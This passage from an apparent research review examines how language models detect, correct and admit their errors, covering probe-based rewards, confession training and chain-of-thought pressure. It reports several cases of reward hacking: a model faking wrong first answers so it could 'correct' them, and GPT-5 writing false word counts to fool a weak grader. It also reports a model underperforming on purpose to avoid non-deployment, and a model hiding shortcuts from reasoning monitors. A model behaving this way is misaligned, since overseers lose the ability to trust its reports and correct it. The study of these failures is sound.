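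The rate expected by chance was 74.7%, because a few kinds of failure were very common, so the observed rate was about 11 points higher than chance. Trying again without advice worked about as well as following two of the three kinds of advice the models had written for themselves, and reasoning models gained no more than the others. The researchers, not the models, detected the errors, so these results concern only correction. They suggest that some of the gains from reflection come just from having another attempt.

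### Making corrections less rare in training

A model can learn from rewarded corrections only if it sometimes makes them. Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* that corrections were extremely rare in a model that reasons about images. When they added "Wait" after its finished answers, 0.3% of the answers changed from wrong to right and 0.2% from right to wrong. Adding "Wait" had been far more effective on the errors Tsui inserted.

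Octopus is a training method that recombines the model's attempts. For each question, the model writes eight responses, each containing a first attempt, a marker and a second attempt. A program can pair any first attempt with any second one, which gives 64 combinations. If four of the first attempts are wrong and four of the second attempts are right, 16 combinations go from wrong to right. Octopus trains the model on a selection of these combinations that balances successes and failures.

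Ding and colleagues tried a reward of 1 for a wrong answer followed by a right one and 0.75 for two right answers. After about 200 training steps, the model began to reason correctly, state a wrong first answer on purpose, and then "correct" it. They prevented this by training only the second attempt at first. Later they also trained the first attempt, but only in examples where both attempts were right or both were wrong. SCoRe's bonus for corrections creates the same incentive when $\alpha$ is above 1, but Kumar and colleagues' results on MATH show no sign of this behavior, since first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus.

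Octopus averaged 71.7% on seven tests, compared with 70.7% for the best ordinary reinforcement learning and 67.4% for the same method without recombination. Pairing attempts at random gave 68.6%, so the choice of pairs mattered, not just their number. Accuracy was also higher after the marker than before it.

But the recombined examples are poorly suited to teaching error detection. The model wrote each second attempt after a different first attempt, so the second attempt can't refer to the specific mistake in the one it is now paired with. To make the pairs coherent, the researchers had also taught the model to write every second attempt as a complete solution. Octopus probably teaches a model to solve the problem again without being misled by its first attempt.

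### Unreadable answers that look like errors

Some apparent self-correction is only a second chance to write an answer that the grading program can read. Suppose that 60 of a model's 100 first attempts are right, 20 are wrong and 20 stop before reaching an answer. If the model finishes those 20 during a review and gets 15 right, its accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, although it has not changed any answer it had already given.

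In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) separated the effect of changed answers from the effect of readability. In 12 tests where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, readability usually had the larger effect. They also took reasoning that models had already written and forced it to end in a readable answer. In a typical test, this removed about 71% of the difference between the apparent effect of revision and the effect of changed answers.

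The pattern also appeared in two large models from 2026, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Review seemed to raise their accuracy by up to 27.5 points, but the answers they changed had a net effect of exactly zero in all five tests. The samples were small, so the tests could have missed a modest effect. The smaller models with 4 to 12 billion parameters also rarely changed a readable answer. The smallest, with 0.8 and 2 billion, changed more answers, often for the worse.

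Zhang's results for 29 models with downloadable weights need the same caution. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on cause and effect. More forceful instructions to switch answers spoiled more right answers than they fixed wrong ones. Llama 3.1 8B had one of the largest gains, 25.5 points on school mathematics, but only 17.4% of its first answers were right. Venhoff and colleagues measured 45.6% accuracy on the same collection of problems for the base version, which has not been trained as a chatbot. Many of the first answers in Zhang's test were probably cut off or unreadable, in which case the gain is weak evidence of correction.

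### Measuring detection separately

To test whether training improves detection, researchers could have a model judge its own right and wrong answers before revising them, then repeat the test after training. Higher sensitivity (d') after training would be evidence of better detection, but a shift in the criterion (c) alone would not. Researchers would also need to measure first-answer accuracy and count corrections made along the way separately.

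Some recent work partly separates these abilities. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) gave a small Qwen3 model chains of arithmetic with one inserted error and asked for the earliest wrong step. The model often identified it exactly, but because every chain contained an error, it did not have to decide whether there was one. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes training in which a model marks a step as wrong before writing a replacement, so a researcher could also count how often it marks a correct step as wrong.

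## Training on internal signals and on admissions of error

SCoRe and most training for reasoning models reward right answers, so a model can earn the reward without using whatever error signal it has. Some researchers instead use probes on a model's activations to determine the reward. Others reward a model for admitting what it did wrong.

### Rewards from probes

A program can mark a sum automatically, but checking a long answer about history or law means looking up dozens of separate claims. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained probes to take over most of this work. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro pick out the checkable claims in long answers and look them up on the web. Probes on the activations of a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, then learned to predict Gemini's verdicts. The researchers, who work at the AI company Goodfire, used these probes to train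 Gemma:

1. Gemma writes a long answer. One probe finds the words that make up each claim, and another estimates the chance that the claim is false.
2. If that chance is high, the program asks Gemma about the claim in a separate conversation. Gemma chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a passage to match.
3. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the passage. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. Both use the copy's activations to estimate the chance that the passage deals with the error properly.
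4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring passages more likely.

If the claim were that the Suez Canal opened in 1867, a good retraction would say that this date may be wrong, and a good correction would replace it with 1869. Retracting is easier, so the researchers adjusted the rewards to aim for 60 corrections to every 40 retractions. The reward for a passage is

$$\text{reward} = p \times \ell \times s$$

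where $p$ is the probe's estimate, $\ell$ rates how readable the passage is, and $s$ rates whether it stays on topic. The original Gemma supplies the last two ratings in words. Because the scores multiply, an unreadable passage earns almost nothing even if the probe rates it highly.

Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 if Gemini had graded every passage. But the probes learned what counts as an error from Gemini, so Gemma was not learning from its own judgment alone.

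### Where the 58% reduction comes from

After training, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. For each flagged claim, Gemma wrote 32 passages, and the program chose between retracting and correcting by majority vote, then took the passage with the highest probe score. It put this passage in place of the claim, and Gemma continued writing from there. The reduction has three parts:

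| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Passages placed in the text lead to fewer false claims later on | 35 |
| Passages retract or correct the flagged claims themselves | 13 |

The largest part of the reduction fits Chakrabarti's evidence that one false claim makes another more likely. Prasad and colleagues also suggest that Gemma becomes more cautious when it reads its own corrections. The number of claims per answer fell by 7%, from 63.6 to 59.1, so making fewer claims does not explain most of the reduction.

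When the program left the passages out of the text, the total reduction was 31%. The original Gemma achieved about the same reduction without further training when it had the probes and put its passages in the text. Roughly half of the headline result can therefore be achieved by telling an ordinary model where to look and letting it continue from its own correction.

Only the 10 points from fewer initial errors were achieved without help from a probe. The rewards applied to the separate conversations about flagged claims and not to the long answers, so practice at fixing claims seems to have made the model's initial claims more accurate. The trained model made as many claims as before, and its next-token predictions had changed 10–20% more on false claims than on true ones, although this varied between training runs. These results don't show whether the model became better at noticing its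 errors. To test that, researchers could switch off the probes and count how often the trained model takes back wrong claims and right ones.

Gemma also failed to correct or retract many errors after the program had pointed them out. Of every 100 hallucinations, the probes caught 56, of which Gemma corrected about 12, retracted about 20 and handled 24 badly. About 15% of the claims that the probes flagged were true. The headline figure doesn't distinguish a model with the judgment to maintain these true claims from one that has learned to retract any claim that someone questions.

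The researchers also compared the probes with Gemma's own ratings. The original Gemma wrote 256 passages for each error and rated each passage from 1 to 10. Passages chosen by probe score succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than passages chosen by these ratings. Prasad and colleagues conclude that Gemma represents an ordering it cannot put into words. They may be right, but the probes were also trained on many passages that Gemini had graded, while Gemma rated the passages without such training.

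### Satisfying a probe without fixing the error

A common worry about using probes in training is that the model will learn to satisfy the probe instead of doing what the probe is supposed to measure. Gemma could do this by changing its activations so that the probe gives a bad passage a good score, or by finding wording that misleads the probe.

The frozen copy blocks the first way because training never changes it, so Gemma can affect the score only through the words it writes. The ratings for readability and topic make the second way harder, since they catch nonsense that happens to score well. They would not catch a fluent false correction, such as one that gave 1871 as the year the canal opened.

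By Gemini's grading, the share of errors Gemma fixed was still rising when training stopped after 360 steps, which is good evidence that Gemma had not merely learned to mislead the probes. The evaluation used the same grader as the probes' training data and similar prompts, so the probes could have learned Gemini's mistakes and passed them on. Prasad and colleagues audited samples by hand to check for this. They acknowledge that with more training, misleading the probes might become easier than learning the task.

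The reward did not use the two probes that find doubtful claims, which matters for anyone who wants to monitor the trained model. If a developer rewarded Gemma for a low error score on its own activations, a low score afterwards could mean either that the answer was right or that training had changed the activations so that the probe no longer detected the error.

### Confessions

OpenAI trains models to report their own errors. After a model answers, a system message prompts it to write a "confession", in which it lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can keep the reward it got by cheating and get an additional reward for admitting it.

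Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to get the second reward. If a false confession fools the reward model half the time, an honest one gets more reward on average as long as the reward model accepts it more than half the time. That is likely when the language model can show exactly how it cheated.

An experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking supports this. The model had to write text with a set number of words in each sentence. The grader, a weaker model that was bad at counting, scored both the answers and the confessions. GPT-5 learned to write a number such as "(12)" after each sentence, whatever the true count, and the grader missed more and more of these failures. But under the same grader, the model's confessions improved until it was admitting nearly all of the failures. Checking one sentence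 that the model has pointed out is presumably easier than checking them all.

OpenAI also ran tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, including hallucination. On average, the chance that the model broke its instructions and did not admit it was 4.4%. As worded, this is a share of all responses, so the share of misbehaviour that the model failed to admit depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be 22% if the model misbehaved in 20% of its responses (4.4/20), and about 9% if it misbehaved in half of them.

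#### Better detection or plainer admissions

Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had done nothing wrong, the training changed its confessions little, because they were already mostly accurate. When it had misbehaved, it became more likely to say it had failed an objective and less likely to say it was unsure.

If a model admits more errors after training and makes few new false admissions, its sensitivity (d') has normally risen, but training may instead have moved its criterion without improving detection. This could happen if the untrained model mostly said it was unsure when it had misbehaved. Its reports would already have separated good behaviour from bad, and training could have taught it to write "failed" where it used to write "unsure". Users would still benefit, because a plain admission is easier to act on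 than a vague doubt.

The results varied between tests. In one, the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. After training, it often admitted to giving wrong answers but left out the reason, which was to stay under the limit.

#### Errors the model does not know about

Most of the missing admissions came from cases where the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised its mistake. The argument that honesty is easiest does not apply to these cases. A model that has wrongly learned the date 1867 has no evidence that it is wrong, and its report that the date is right is as hard to check as the date itself. The reward model has no list of right answers, so it may reward that report. Confession training is therefore a promising way to reduce misreporting but a poor way to supply an error signal that the model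 lacks. It is also hard to tell from a transcript alone whether a model missed its mistake or hid it, so the division between confusion and dishonesty is less certain than the count of missing admissions.

Barak and colleagues think a confessing model has an advantage over outside monitors because it can draw on the activations from when it wrote its answer. They had not yet tested whether models confess more accurately about their own answers than about another model's. Khullar and colleagues found that models rated their own work too leniently, which suggests that familiarity with an answer could also make a model's confessions less accurate.

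Training a model to admit one kind of fault may help it admit others. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which models that learned to admit factual mistakes in simple question answering also became more likely to admit hidden goals that researchers had trained into them. The paper's own method trains honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights used only for the report. Training the adapter therefore cannot change the model's answers, unlike confession training, which changes the weights that produce them.

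### Censored models judging their own answers

Some models give false answers to questions they can demonstrably answer correctly. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied models whose Chinese developers had trained them to avoid or contradict certain political facts. When asked 90 questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the models often gave false answers but occasionally told the truth.

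One of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, gave 26% of the relevant facts over ten attempts at each question. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, it gave 73%. The examples did not contain the missing facts, so the model must have had them already.

The researchers then asked each model to judge its own answers in two ways. In the first, they presented the answer as another model's and asked whether it was accurate. The censored models did this nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model that had also supplied the reference facts. In the second, they asked in the next turn whether the model had said anything inaccurate or biased. The larger model, Qwen3-32B, still did fairly well but admitted to more errors that it had not made. The smaller model admitted to errors more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

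This is stronger evidence for the ownership explanation than Tsui's test of natural errors, because the small models in Tsui's test often could not solve the problem, while the censored models knew the facts. But the two requests were worded differently, so the apparent author may not explain the whole difference. The test of the censored models was also easier than everyday checking, because the researchers left out partly true answers. The false answers often repeat official phrases too, so a model could identify them without checking the facts.

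Probes trained on unrelated material also detected the false answers, about as well as the smaller model's own verdicts did and less well than the larger model's. Each pair of training examples contained the same statement, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate, so the probes could not have learned the political facts from them. The probe results and the models' own judgments together make misreporting a plausible explanation here. However, developers had given these models a specific reason to say false things, which is not the case for ordinary errors such as getting the date of a canal wrong.

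### Admissions that training leaves to chance

*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to a model's existing habit of admitting failure when developers reward only right answers. The researchers repeated the same training many times. The main task was to combine four numbers in a calculation that reaches a target. The models first learned from examples that included reports of failure, except for the largest model, which got its instructions in the prompt. The models then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded only success.

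| Model | Training runs | Problems solved | Failures admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 20 | 34–49% | 26–90% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 20 | 38–49% | 7–90% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 8 | 30–62% | 6–63% |

Each range spans the lowest to the highest result among the runs. In the two small models, the share of failures admitted varied far more between runs than ability did. Training did not steadily lower this share. The first model admitted 68% of its failures before reinforcement learning and 63% on average afterwards, and half of the runs ended higher than they began. Tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic were enough to produce runs that admitted 19% or 85% of failures.

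The same was true of a phrase unrelated to admissions. The researchers put "Thanks for the question" in the training examples without any rule for its use, and it then appeared in anywhere from none to 90% of responses, depending on the run. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, nearly every run followed the rule. How often a behaviour appears after training seems to depend on chance if nothing specifies when it should occur.

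A low rate of admission is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot detect its failures. Inserting the paragraph break that normally came before a report made admissions more frequent and more consistent. Adding a message that a checker had found the attempt wrong did not further increase their consistency. In this format, a cue to start reporting mattered more than information about the failure. But what limited admissions varied with the task and format, and Feng and colleagues stress that a model that does not admit an error may or may not have recognised it.

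Developers could reward admissions of error, as OpenAI does, but this works only if the model still sometimes produces them. Feng and colleagues tried penalising the model for drifting from its starting version on failed attempts. In 20 runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the penalty cut the standard deviation of admission rates from 18.9 to 8.9 percentage points, but the models solved somewhat fewer problems. In a 7-billion-parameter version, the share of failed attempts that the model falsely claimed were successful fell from 27% to 14%, and it solved slightly more problems. The large variation between runs may not occur in all models, since smaller experiments with the Gemma and Phi model families did not show it.

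### Rewards that depend on the written reasoning

Confession training rewards a model for admitting what it did wrong. Rewards that depend on what a model writes in its reasoning can discourage such admissions. A reward hack is a way of scoring well without doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests but does not work. Google estimated the effect on admissions by measuring how often a model mentioned its reward hacks in a small training run that was not part of any model it released.

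Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

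These percentages measure different things. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the signs in its solutions. The shortcuts it didn't mention would have increased from about 11 to 46, while those it discussed would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop would then have come from the model using fewer telltale words, not from it discussing fewer shortcuts. Someone who monitored the reasoning by searching for those words would have seen an apparent large improvement while the model's conduct got worse.

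In a similar run without the pressure on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the pressure changed what the model wrote. It is less clear that the pressure caused the extra shortcuts, because ordinary rewards for passing tests can encourage those too. Training made text about shortcuts less likely, so the model may have stopped mentioning them without any plan to deceive.

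Developers can also accidentally let rewards depend on written reasoning. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses Anthropic's disclosure that a technical error had exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and it went unnoticed for a long time. Whether the exposure penalized admissions of error, or had some other effect, depends on how the reward function responded to the exposed reasoning.
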